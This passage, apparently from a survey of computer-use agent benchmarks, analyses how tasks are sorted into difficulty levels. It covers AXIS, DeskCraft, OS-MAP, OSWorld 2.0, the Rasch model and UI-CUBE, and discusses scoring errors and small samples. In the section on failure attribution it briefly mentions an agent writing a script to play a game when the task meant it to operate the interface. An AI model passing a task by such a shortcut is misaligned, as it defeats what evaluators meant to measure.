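AXIS is an agent that works in Microsoft Word, mostly through the program's application programming interface (API) instead of its menus. To test it, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AXIS*, divided Word tasks into two levels. A task belongs to the harder level, L2, only if it meets all three of these conditions:

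- It needs at least three interactions with the interface.
- It uses a control more than two levels down in the menu hierarchy.
- It involves at least one switch between tabs of the ribbon, the strip of commands at the top of the window.

All other tasks are L1. A ribbon tab has depth 0, so the text highlighting button on the Home tab has depth 1.

Here, a high rating on one scale can't make up for a low rating on another, as it could in an average. Restyling fifty headings from the Home tab would be an L1 task, however long it took. One actual L1 task is to type a title, center it and set it in 20-point Arial, which takes more than three interactions but uses only one tab. An L2 task requires a table, A4 paper, vertical text and a watermark, whose controls are on different tabs.

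The rule also doesn't specify whether a tab that Word opens automatically counts as a switch. This happens in another L1 task, inserting a header and a footer, because Word opens an extra tab when someone edits a header.

Lu and colleagues had 20 people do five tasks by hand and then give the same tasks to two agents, AXIS and one that mainly clicks through the interface.

| Method | Success, L1 | Success, L2 | Average time, L1 | Average time, L2 |
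|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.5% | 61.8 seconds | 167.6 seconds |
| Agent using the interface | 75.0% | 45.0% | 104.6 seconds | 155.5 seconds |
| AXIS | 98.3% | 95.0% | 18.2 seconds | 57.1 seconds |

The levels predicted failure well for the agent that clicked but hardly at all for AXIS, probably because the three conditions describe a route through menus that AXIS can often replace with one call. The evidence is thin, though, since only two of the five tasks were L2.

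Requiring every condition keeps the hard level small. The VisualWebArena ratings show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule for calling a task hard | Tasks | Share of benchmark | GPT-4V success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard on both scales | 135 | 15% | 8.9% |
| Average of 2.5 or more | 308 | 34% | 10.1% |
| Hard on at least one scale | 410 | 45% | 12.2% |

GPT-4V's success rate on the "hard" tasks changes little, but the number of those tasks triples. The strictest rule helps find tasks that combine several demands. The loosest would suit someone who wants to exclude every task with any serious obstacle.

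### Levels as rules for writing tasks

*DeskCraft* covers 11 desktop applications, including the 3D program Blender and the video editor Kdenlive. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) decided what each of its levels should contain before they wrote the tasks. For each application, they first prepared a design document that set out the available files, the permitted levels, the expected output and how a script would check it.

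An L1 task consists of one operation with one main property to check, such as freezing a spreadsheet row or exporting a sound file. An L2 task combines two to four dependent operations, such as adding formulas and then sorting the sheet, but one compact check should still be enough to verify the result. An L3 task requires a finished piece of work with several dependent edits. In the image editor GIMP, for example, the agent may have to deliver both the exported images and a well-organized project file.

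This approach lets designers plan how many tasks to have at each level and reject a draft that doesn't fit, but it doesn't guarantee that the levels will differ in difficulty. The table shows success rates on the 386 tasks that have levels, with the average number of steps in parentheses.

| Agent | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.7% (30.8) | 41.0% (48.8) | 21.6% (77.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% (25.0) | 40.7% (44.3) | 9.5% (71.2) |
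| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22.3% (28.5) | 11.1% (47.9) | 1.9% (65.3) |
| EvoCUA-32B | 19.9% (51.3) | 10.7% (72.8) | 1.0% (94.5) |

L1 and L2 tasks were about equally hard for the two strongest agents, although the L2 runs were much longer. GPT-5.4 solved 40.7% of the L2 tasks, but it would have solved between 2% and 15% if each task were a chain of two to four typical L1 operations that failed independently of one another.

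The choice of software probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues note that some of the professional applications have more L1 tasks, while common applications have more L2 and L3 tasks. They list 21 L1 tasks for the video editor Kdenlive and none for the word processor LibreOffice Writer. A single operation in an unfamiliar video editor can easily be harder than three operations in a browser. A single operation can also take many steps, since GPT-5.4's successful L1 runs averaged 22.

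Even with written rules, the levels don't seem to have been completely stable. The breakdown lists 126 L1, 147 L2 and 113 L3 tasks, but GPT-5.4's success rates fit task counts of 141, 140 and 105. At least 15 tasks would have to change level to reconcile the two sets of counts.

### Ladders of capability

Some benchmarks list the abilities an agent should have and rank them into levels. Some of the higher levels just test a different ability, even though they sound harder.

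*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its five levels on how the user and the agent divide the work. It borrows the idea from the levels of driving automation, which run from a car that assists the driver to one that drives itself.

| Level | The user's part | The agent's part | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Plans the work and dictates each operation | Carries out the operation | 25 |
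| L2 | Sets the goal and steps in after a failure | Plans and acts in predictable conditions | 234 |
| L3 | Sets the goal | Also adapts when something unexpected happens | 115 |
| L4 | Sets a broad goal and checks the result | Breaks the goal down and coordinates applications and tools | 42 |
| L5 | Gives no explicit instruction | Anticipates what the user needs and starts the work | 0 |

Chen and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one goal, changing the desktop wallpaper every day. At L1, the user has to tell the agent what to click, while at L5 the agent offers to make the change without being asked. The result is the same either way, so the level describes how much of the job the agent takes over.

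OS-MAP orders tasks mainly by kind. Difficulty should also tend to rise with level, because an agent that coordinates a whole workflow has to plan and carry out its parts. In the 2025 experiments, the best agent solved 11.4% of all tasks, and success was close to zero at the higher levels. But under the definitions, an L1 click on a tiny icon could still be harder than an L2 task in a familiar menu.

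The benchmark reuses 255 OSWorld tasks, which therefore have both an automation level and a human time. These two measures can imply different difficulty, since a task that takes a person 50 seconds could still need an L3 agent if a dialog interrupts it.

OS-MAP combines the levels with a second scale, generalization scope. An agent has scope S1 if it can handle one scenario, such as managing a calendar. It has S2 if it can handle several scenarios in one domain, such as work, and S3 if it can do so in most or all of the benchmark's six domains. This scale grades the agent's breadth rather than the difficulty of its tasks, so an S1 agent could do a much harder task than any an S3 agent can do.

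MMBench-GUI has four levels: understanding what is on a screen, locating an element, completing a task in one application, and completing a task across several. The first two test skills that the last two rely on, but the scores aren't on the same scale. If an agent answers 80% of questions about screenshots correctly and finishes 30% of single-application tasks, the gap doesn't necessarily show that the tasks are harder, because the two percentages measure different things. Only the third and fourth levels both measure success on whole tasks, and the number of applications is an imperfect guide to difficulty. ProSoftArena, a benchmark for professional software, also places workflows across several programs above work in a single program.

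OSUniverse comes closest to a ranked scale of difficulty. Its five levels (paper, wood, bronze, silver and gold) run from precise clicking to long tasks in several applications. The designers calibrated the first version against people and agents. They wanted an average office worker to be able to do every task, while the best agents of 2025 scored no more than 50%. But this calibration applies to the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't show that each level is harder than the one below it.

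### Challenge tags and failure attribution

OSWorld 2.0 also describes its tasks with ten challenge tags, which have no order and can overlap. Earlier sections covered eight of them. The other two are tutorial following (22 tasks), where the agent has to learn a procedure from a guide, a video or an earlier piece of work, and multimodal editing (30 tasks), which covers images, sound, video and 3D objects. The 108 tasks have 290 tags in total, or about 2.7 each.

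A tag can preserve information that a single level, such as "hard", would lose. For example, *OSWORLD 2.0* describes an expense task that involves following the reimbursement guidelines, combining sources, reacting to a new email, asking the user about missing evidence and finding personal details in an old report.

Counting the tags wouldn't produce a good level, though, because a task that needs one skill an agent is bad at can be harder for it than a task that needs five it is fairly good at. The FreeCAD task would have about two tags, for visual precision and editing a 3D object, while the expense task would have five. Yet the documented expense run scored more than twice as high as the FreeCAD run.

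Scores by tag also reflect everything else in the task, so the OSWorld 2.0 audit labels each tagged challenge as handled, blocked or untested.

Suppose an agent completes two of ten tasks tagged for tutorial following. Its completion rate of 20% makes tutorials look like a major weakness. An audit might find that it followed the tutorial correctly in four tasks, failed because of the tutorial in one, and never got as far as the tutorial in the other five. The share of challenges it handled after reaching them is then

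$$\frac{\text{handled}}{\text{handled} + \text{blocked}} = \frac{4}{4 + 1} = 80\%$$

Tutorials now look like a strength, and the developers should find out why the agent so often fails before reaching them. The 80% may overstate the agent's skill, since the tasks in which it reached a tutorial could have been the easier ones. When a large share is untested, the benchmark provides little evidence about the skill, whatever the score.

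The "untested" label also covers shortcuts, such as GPT-5.5's script that played the dinosaur game. But a workaround that a user could reasonably accept counts as "handled", so the auditor has to judge what the task was supposed to test. That judgment is harder when a task's demands are closely related. In one video-editing task, agents had to copy the style of a video tutorial. They worked out the edit from still frames but lost the timing of the transitions. That could be a failure to follow the tutorial, a failure to edit video, or both.

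### Levels based on agents' own results

Designers can also skip the criteria and grade tasks by how well agents perform on them. OSWorld 2.0 does this by applying cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3 to the mean partial score of five models.

Because scores improve with each generation of models, these levels describe the agents as much as the tasks. The Rasch model, a standard tool for analyzing exams, separates the two. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale, and estimates them together from the results:

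$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals the agent's ability. The chance is 73% if the agent's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

In the Rasch model, an agent with ability 0 has a 30% chance of solving a task with difficulty 0.85. That is about where OSWorld 2.0's hard level begins, though the comparison is loose because OSWorld 2.0 applies its cut-offs to partial scores. A new agent with ability 2 would solve the same task 76% of the time. Under fixed cut-offs, the task would move directly from the edge of hard to easy. In the Rasch model, its difficulty would stay at 0.85, and the agent's higher ability would account for the improvement.

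METR's time-horizon curve, which researchers already use for agents, is closely related to the Rasch model. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the agent's time horizon, and difficulty to the logarithm of the human completion time. The main difference is that METR sets difficulties in advance from human completion times, while researchers fitting a Rasch model estimate them from which agents succeed.

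The Rasch model makes the strong assumption that the gap in difficulty between two tasks is the same for every agent. If one task is two units harder than another, the odds of success on it are 7.4 times lower for both weak and strong agents. VisualWebArena's results allow a rough check because they cover three agents based on GPT-4. One got only text, another also got written captions for the images, and the third, GPT-4V, saw the screen. Each odds ratio below is the odds of success on the easy group divided by the odds on the hard group.

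| Agent | Up to 3 actions | 10 or more actions | Odds ratio | Visually easy | Visually hard | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 14.8% | 2.4% | 7.1 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| With captions | 20.1% | 7.8% | 3.0 | 16.9% | 8.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4V | 25.8% | 10.5% | 3.0 | 21.4% | 12.4% | 1.9 |

The visual ratios are close to each other, as the model predicts, and two of the three action ratios are also close. Long tasks were relatively harder for the text-only agent, but it solved only seven of them, so its ratio is uncertain.

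GPT-4V's odds of success were 2.7 times the text-only agent's on visually easy tasks and 2.8 times on visually hard ones, although Koh and colleagues conclude that multimodal models have an advantage especially on visually hard tasks. One likely reason for the similarity is that every task in the benchmark needs some visual information, so an agent without it is at a disadvantage even on tasks rated visually easy.

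The assumption that difficulty is a single number clearly fails elsewhere. On OS-Omni, Gemini 4 Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on Linux but lost to it on iOS. Under that assumption, the agent with the higher ability should win on both, apart from chance. Fitting such results would require separate abilities for different platforms or demands, which brings back something like challenge tags.

A more practical problem is that the model can't give a finite difficulty to a task that no agent solves without further assumptions, because the results show only that the task is too hard for all of them. In OSWorld 2.0's breakdown by human time, this applies to at least the 17 longest tasks. If every agent solves a task, the results show only that it is easy enough for all of them, so the model can't give it a finite difficulty either. The method works best when many agents of very different abilities have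 tried a benchmark, which is rarely the case at launch.

### One task under many schemes

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the totals from five emailed receipts into a spreadsheet, a task that takes a person 25 actions and four minutes across two applications. The table shows how this task would rank under the schemes described so far and under GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants. GAIA's level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps, level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps.

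| Scheme | What decides the level | Level of the receipts task |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Actions | Hard |
| OSWorld | Human time | Hard |
| OSWorld 2.0, human time | Skilled human time | Easy |
| ADEPTS | Active human time | Tier 2 of 5 |
| VisualWebArena | Average of actions and visual demands | Medium to hard |
| AXIS | Interactions, menu depth and ribbon switches, all required | L1 of 2 |
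| DeskCraft | Number and dependence of operations | Probably L2 of 3 |
| MobileGen | Actions and applications, rated separately | Medium on both |
| GAIA | Steps and tools | Level 2 or 3 of 3 |
| WorkArena++ | How the agent gets its instructions | L2 with listed steps, L3 with a ticket |
| OS-MAP | Division of work between user and agent | L2 or L4 of 5 |
| MMBench-GUI | Type of test and number of applications | L4 of 4 |
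| OSWorld 2.0, agent results | Mean partial score of five models | Unknown until agents try it |

Several of these ratings depend on details of the task. In VisualWebArena, the task is hard on the action scale. If the receipts are photographs with small print, it is also hard on the visual scale, and therefore hard overall. If the totals appear in large type in the emails, the average of the two scores falls to 2.5 or below. In OS-MAP, the task looks like L2 if the user names the emails and the spreadsheet, but switching between applications is part of the definition of L4. The GAIA level depends on whether opening an email and reading the total counts as one step or several.

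OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 grade the task differently because their time cut-offs are so far apart. AXIS's grade differs from Online-Mind2Web's because, although the 25 actions easily satisfy AXIS's first condition, copying numbers into cells doesn't require a deep menu or another ribbon tab.

The task would probably be easy for recent agents, even though it would be hard by the criteria of Online-Mind2Web and OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7's results on OSWorld 2.0 imply a success rate of 99.4% per action, and at that rate an agent would finish the task 86% of the time. This estimate accounts only for the task's length.

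Changing the number of receipts affects the schemes differently. With two receipts, a person working at the same pace would need 10 actions and 96 seconds. The task would drop to medium in Online-Mind2Web and OSWorld but stay hard on VisualWebArena's action scale. With ten receipts, a person would have twice as much to copy, but none of the levels based on actions or time would change.

Changing the content could matter more. Suppose one of the emails corrects the total on an earlier receipt. The agent would need perhaps one or two more actions, and the levels based on actions, time and applications would stay the same. But if the agent used the old total, the spreadsheet would be wrong even if it copied every number accurately. Of the schemes here, only OSWorld 2.0's tags include a category for this, called conflict disambiguation.

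## Problems of loosely defined tiers

The receipts task has different levels under different schemes because the schemes have different rules. If a rule is vague, two people using the same scheme can also give the same task different levels.

### Levels that depend on the annotator

*GUIDE* (Chawla, Jha and colleagues, 2024) sorts tasks on websites such as Gmail and the design site Canva into three levels. Level 1 tasks need "minimal" decision-making, Level 2 tasks "moderate" and Level 3 tasks "substantial".

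Two annotators can read GUIDE's definitions carefully and still assign the same task to different levels. Suppose the task is to schedule a meeting with a colleague at a time when both people are free. One annotator might see a few clicks and a form to fill in, which is one of GUIDE's own examples of Level 2. The other might see that the agent has to compare two calendars, choose between several gaps, and handle the case where there is no gap. That sounds like Level 3, which covers dynamic problem-solving and exceptions.

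The number of steps doesn't clearly determine a task's level either. Level 1 tasks are single-step according to one passage, but according to another, simpler tasks often take one to five actions. A task that requires three clicks on clearly labeled buttons could therefore be Level 1 or Level 2.

In GUIDE, Chawla and colleagues list five criteria for difficulty: the number of actions, cognitive load, combining data, changes in the interface, and exceptions. They give no weights or thresholds for combining them. If an annotator rated each criterion from 1 to 3, all five ratings would match in only three of the 243 possible sets. The ratings probably tend to rise together, but many tasks would still have mixed ratings, and GUIDE has no rule for assigning those tasks to a tier. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' judgments can introduce bias, but they don't report how often annotators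 agreed.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two annotators each used three levels equally often, they would agree by chance on a third of the tasks. Agreement on 80% of the tasks would then give a kappa of 0.70.

Published figures on how well reviewers agree about difficulty levels are hard to find. *OmniGUI* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports an agreement score (kappa) of 0.84 after a second reviewer independently labeled 100 recordings, but those labels record which kind of ability a task tests, not how hard it is.

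Agreement between annotators can also depend on how fine a judgment they have to make. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues, two AI judges reached a kappa of 0.71 on whether a recorded failure was genuine, but only 0.41 on its cause. Judging difficulty is probably more like judging the cause of a failure.

More careful reading won't always remove the disagreement. Epoch AI had two people review OSWorld, and they disagreed about an instruction to align a textbox on a slide to the right. One thought it could mean either moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and the other thought it more clearly meant aligning the text. They noticed that whichever reviewer knew more about the usual standards for slides, images or code was less likely to find an instruction hopelessly ambiguous.

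A numerical rule avoids most of these problems. MemGUI-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, rates a task easy if it takes up to 20 steps, medium if it takes 21 to 40, and hard if it takes more. One person records a route, a second checks that it works and is as short as possible, and a third settles any differences. The cut-offs are still arbitrary, since a 15-action task would be easy here and hard on Online-Mind2Web, but readers can see why the labels differ.

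### UI-CUBE's two tiers

UiPath's benchmark UI-CUBE has 136 simple tasks, most of which involve a single type of control, and 90 complex ones. Fifty of the complex tasks are jobs such as compiling quarterly sales figures, and the other 40 take place in imitations of business applications, including Salesforce and SAP.

The table shows success rates from Cristescu and colleagues. The agents' rates are averaged over three screen resolutions. The last column is a prediction based only on task length.

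| | Simple | Complex | Complex, predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 61.2% | 85% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% | 5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 10.5% | 7% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% | 6% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% | 14% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% | 30% |

Cristescu and colleagues call the drop a "capability cliff". They conclude that agents have architectural limits in memory, planning and coordination, which better training or prompting won't fix. They argue mainly from a comparison with people, in which agents scored 68–87% of the human score on simple tasks but only 15–32% on complex ones. They say this ratio should have stayed about the same if the complex tasks were merely a bigger version of the same challenge.

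But longer tasks can lower the ratio even without such a limit. People needed 5.6 steps on the average simple task and 41.4 on the average complex one, or 7.4 times as many. The compounding formula for actions therefore predicts a success rate of $s^{7.4}$ on complex tasks for an agent that scores $s$ on simple ones. These predictions, shown in the last column, range from 5% to 30% for the agents. The actual scores were 9.5% to 19.4%, so we would expect a drop of roughly this size from length alone. The formula is crude, and memory may still have caused many of the failures, but the size of the drop isn't evidence that it did.

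The comparison with people also depends on the measure. When measured by odds of success, the drop from simple to complex tasks was larger for people (a factor of about 30) than for any of the agents (factors of 15 to 23).

### Why the cliff has several possible causes

The tiers differ in more than length. The complex tasks also use business applications that many people have never seen. Many of these tasks require the answer in JSON, a structured text format in which a missing comma can make the whole answer invalid. The checks are often so strict that one wrong entry after dozens of correct ones can fail the task. These differences all appear at once, so readers can't tell from the two scores which one mattered most.

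The human results suggest that the other differences matter. People did much worse on the complex tasks than length alone predicts, and Cristescu and colleagues attribute this partly to typing JSON by hand and to the unfamiliar software. In the imitation of Workday, a human resources application, people needed only 14.3 steps on average but failed 37.5% of the tasks. They failed the same share in Salesforce, where they needed 55.5 steps, though each application has only eight tasks.

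Cristescu and colleagues call the human score of 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems. That doesn't follow, since language models write JSON routinely and may know business software better than a first-time user does.

A step limit may also have steepened the drop in scores on complex tasks. UiPath reports on its web page for the benchmark that each agent had at most 50 steps. People averaged 73 to 75 steps on the copy-paste and business-process tasks, which make up more than half of the complex tier. An agent that needed as many steps as a person would have run out on a typical one of these tasks. The paper doesn't mention a limit, and its scores on complex tasks differ slightly from those on the web page, so the limit may not apply to all of the published results.

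The claim that better training won't help is easier to test, and the available evidence goes against it. The three versions of UiPath's agent have the same architecture and differ only in their planning model. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5 raised the score by a relative 63% on complex tasks and 24% on simple ones. Cristescu and colleagues also cite GPT-4o's 3% on the L2 workflows of WorkArena++ as an example of the same sharp drop on complex tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro later solved 41.6% of L2.

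*OSExpert* (2026) used a cleaner design. Its tasks were set in the same environments as OSWorld's, including GIMP and LibreOffice, and were harder only because they were more complex. Existing agents solved at most about 10% of the long tasks, while an agent that first learned skills by exploring the software solved about 30%. This result shows that agents can improve on such tasks without a fundamentally different kind of model, although one could call the skill-learning part a new architecture.

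The best evidence for the memory explanation is the error analysis, in which agents lost their place in repetitive work and repeated or skipped items. The analysis also describes missed clicks, unfamiliar icons and invented entries for fields that should have stayed empty. Cristescu and colleagues don't report how many failures each problem caused.

### Tasks that change tier or drop out of the count

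UI-CUBE places its eight Kanban tasks, which involve moving and editing cards on a project board, in the complex tier when describing the benchmark, but its table of human results lists them under the simple tasks. People solved all eight, in 12.5 seconds and 3.8 steps on average, so the tasks look simple by these measures.

Whether Kanban counts as complex affects the human baseline. The published 61.2% is the unweighted average of seven groups of complex tasks, but only if Kanban is one of them. The average of the other six is 54.7%.

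The number of complex tasks is also unclear. At each resolution, the agents' scores match whole numbers of successes out of 67 tasks, not 90. For example, GPT-5's 28.4% at Full HD is 19 of 67, while the nearest possible scores with 90 tasks are 27.8% and 28.9%. Neither the paper nor UiPath's page explains what happened to the other 23. Depending on how many of those GPT-5 would have solved, its score on the full tier could be anywhere from 21% to 47%.

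### Wrong verdicts and how they distort tiers

Tier scores also depend on whether the benchmark scores each run correctly. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two AI judges examined all 150 runs that the five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of these runs, including every one on which the AI judges disagreed.

| Benchmark | Runs | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
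|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The causes of the errors varied by benchmark. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, while dead search engines and CAPTCHAs interfered with AssistantBench's tasks on the live web. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

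Dong and colleagues don't break the scoring errors down by task difficulty, so we don't know whether hard tasks have more of them than easy ones. The audit's "three-tier" scheme classifies types of failure, such as poor planning or a missed click, rather than task difficulty.

In the audit, 10.7% of recorded failures were really valid results. If that rate held in every tier, an easy tier with a recorded score of 80% would have a true score of about 82%, while a hard tier with a recorded score of 10% would have a true score of almost 20%. Scoring errors would then make the hard tier look harder than it is, since its recorded score would be about half its true score.

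But suppose instead that checkers reject 10% of valid results in every tier. True scores of 80% on easy tasks and 10% on hard tasks would be recorded as 72% and 9%. The easy tier would lose far more points, so the gap between tiers would look smaller. About 29% of the failures recorded on easy tasks would be valid results, compared with only 1% on hard tasks.

The audit looked only at failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks pass bad work. Epoch AI found one such case in OSWorld. A user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the cells in a spreadsheet are too big, but the checker accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. Epoch AI also estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors of some kind.

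### How little a small group can show

Claude Opus 4.7 completed two of the six streaming tasks in OSWorld 2.0, or 33%. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of tasks and $z$ is 1.96. For two successes in six, the interval is about 10% to 70%. The model could be failing nearly all tasks of this kind or solving most of them. With the same success rate on 60 tasks, the interval would still be 23% to 46%, and on 300 tasks it would be 28% to 39%.

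*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for humans were also easy for agents, but this figure may come from a very small sample. If it represents one task out of nine, the confidence interval is 2% to 44%.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives another example, from a benchmark of 184 personal tasks on a simulated user's computer. On the tasks labeled "counterfactual", GPT-5.5 completed 22%, Qwen-CUA 11%, and the other two models none. Those percentages suggest a group of nine tasks, of which GPT-5.5 completed two and Qwen-CUA one. The confidence intervals for two successes (6–55%) and for none (0–30%) overlap widely. *MyPCBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, ran each model once per task and cautions against reading much into small differences between individual results.

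Larger benchmarks can support finer comparisons. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 short tasks covering 97 types of web control, such as sliders and date pickers. The 95% intervals for the agents' overall scores are at most ±1.9 points. In repeated runs on 278 of the tasks, scores varied by no more than 1.4 points, although the results on some borderline tasks changed.

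*MMBench-GUI* (2025) uses 1,194 questions at each level of its test of screen understanding, with the same mix of platforms, so a difference in scores between levels can't come from one level having more phone screens, for example. But this balance doesn't show that annotators put the questions at the right levels.

### Tasks and agents that change after labeling

A difficulty label that is accurate when a benchmark is released can be wrong a year later. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and its checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code. According to Epoch AI, a change to the site's structure would make the task unsolvable, even though a person would find it just as easy as before.

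XLANG Lab dealt with several website changes in its 2025 repair. The speed-testing site speedtest.net had removed an export feature that a task depended on. The ticket site SeatGeek was blocking automated visitors, so the team replaced it with Ticketek, a similar site.

Repairs can also change a task's difficulty. Epoch AI reports that OSWorld's 2025 revision updated most instructions and checkers, although XLANG Lab says it reworded tasks only when necessary. Another 10% or so of the instructions have changed since then. If a repair makes an unfairly difficult task solvable, scores rise even though the agents haven't improved. OSWorld's difficulty levels also rely on human completion times measured before the repairs.

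Testers don't always use the same set of tasks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists OSWorld scores based on 358, 360 and 361 tasks. The effect is small in this case. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% covers 358 tasks, and counting the three missing tasks as failures would lower it to about 85.3%, still ahead of Claude Opus 5's 83.4%. OSWorld 2.0 now has dated versions, so readers can at least see which tasks and checkers a score refers to.

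Difficulty labels can also become outdated when agents get new tools. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only the command line, and replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. One task, filling every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it, can take a person many clicks but needs only a few lines of Python. A level based on clicks or human time is a poor guide to how hard that task is for an agent that writes code.

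### When harder tasks no longer separate agents

Artificial Analysis reported in December 2026 that adding harder tasks, the obvious response to outgrown labels, did not work for its 52 office tasks. The testers made tasks harder until a model failed, removed shortcuts, and expanded the parts that had caused failures, but this produced no fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

Most of the remaining differences between those models come from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100%, GPT-6 Astra 99.9%, GPT-6.1 Terra 99.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 99.5%. The order of the top four therefore depends on two tasks, too few to define a hard tier.

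Building a hard tier from tasks that agents fail also becomes riskier as agents improve, because a larger share of the tier will be broken tasks unless someone checks each one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken and agents fail all of them. An agent that also fails half of the 950 sound tasks will have about 525 failures, of which about 10% are broken tasks. An agent that fails only 2% of the sound tasks will have 69 failures, of which 72% are broken tasks.

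Guan and colleagues had more success making tasks harder. They wrote 912 new tasks around the controls that agents handled worst. Working from screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 mini scored 77.1% on the original set but 37.7% on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.4% of the new tasks. These models are weaker than the ones Artificial Analysis tested, so the new set may not separate today's top models. The results do show that there was still room for harder tasks in some kinds of interaction, especially dragging and precise adjustment.

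### The case for coarse tiers

Rough levels are easy to assign and good enough for some purposes. Chawla and colleagues want to train models on basic tasks before harder ones, and a few mislabeled tasks would probably do little harm to that plan. Someone choosing an easy subset for a weak agent doesn't need exact levels either.

ComponentBench offers the best evidence that rough labels can track difficulty. GPT-5.2 Pro assigned the difficulty levels while writing the tasks, before any agent had tried them. The average success rate still fell steadily, from 87.3% at the lowest level to 65.2% at the highest.

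UI-CUBE's tiers were also useful in practice, whatever caused the cliff, because they showed that agents in 2025 could often operate a single control but rarely finish a whole workflow. Cristescu and colleagues recommend breaking complex work into simple steps that agents can handle, but this helps only if something checks each step before the next one starts. At GPT-5's 84.8% success rate on simple tasks, a chain of seven unchecked steps would succeed about 32% of the time.

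### Separate criteria and matched variants

A coarse tier can show that agents struggle, but not why. ComponentBench also rates each task on seven separate criteria, including how precise the action must be, how crowded the screen is and how many layers of menus or pop-ups are involved. Precision had the strongest correlation with failure, at 0.44, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. The number of layers had a correlation of 0.41 among agents that clicked on screenshots, but only 0.05 among agents using Browser Use, a tool that also reads the page's structure. An average like VisualWebArena's would hide that difference.

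Guan and colleagues also check the ratings after building each page. They replay a recording of a person doing the task and extract 24 features, such as the target's size and the space around it. This can reveal that a task meant to be easy has a tiny button. Some of the features are estimates based on the type of control.

Matched variants change one thing and keep the rest of the task the same, so they give stronger evidence about what makes tasks difficult. ComponentBench runs the same tasks with different inputs for the agent, and GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 83.1% with an accessibility tree to 48.9% with screenshots alone. RealGUINoise adds noise to tasks, and annotators first do the noisy versions themselves to confirm that the noise hasn't changed the goal or made it impossible. DataScope similarly creates its distractor levels by adding data to a fixed workflow.

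The same method could test UI-CUBE's claim about memory. In two versions of a task, an agent could copy the same contact details into the same form, with the details next to the form in one version and on an earlier page in the other. The first version would include a visit to an irrelevant page to keep the number of actions equal. A second pair of versions could ask for the answer in a form in one and in JSON in the other, and a third pair could vary only the number of contacts.

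Such a test would need about 80 tasks in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%, if the two groups were independent. Matched pairs usually require fewer tasks, because the agent attempts both versions of the same task.
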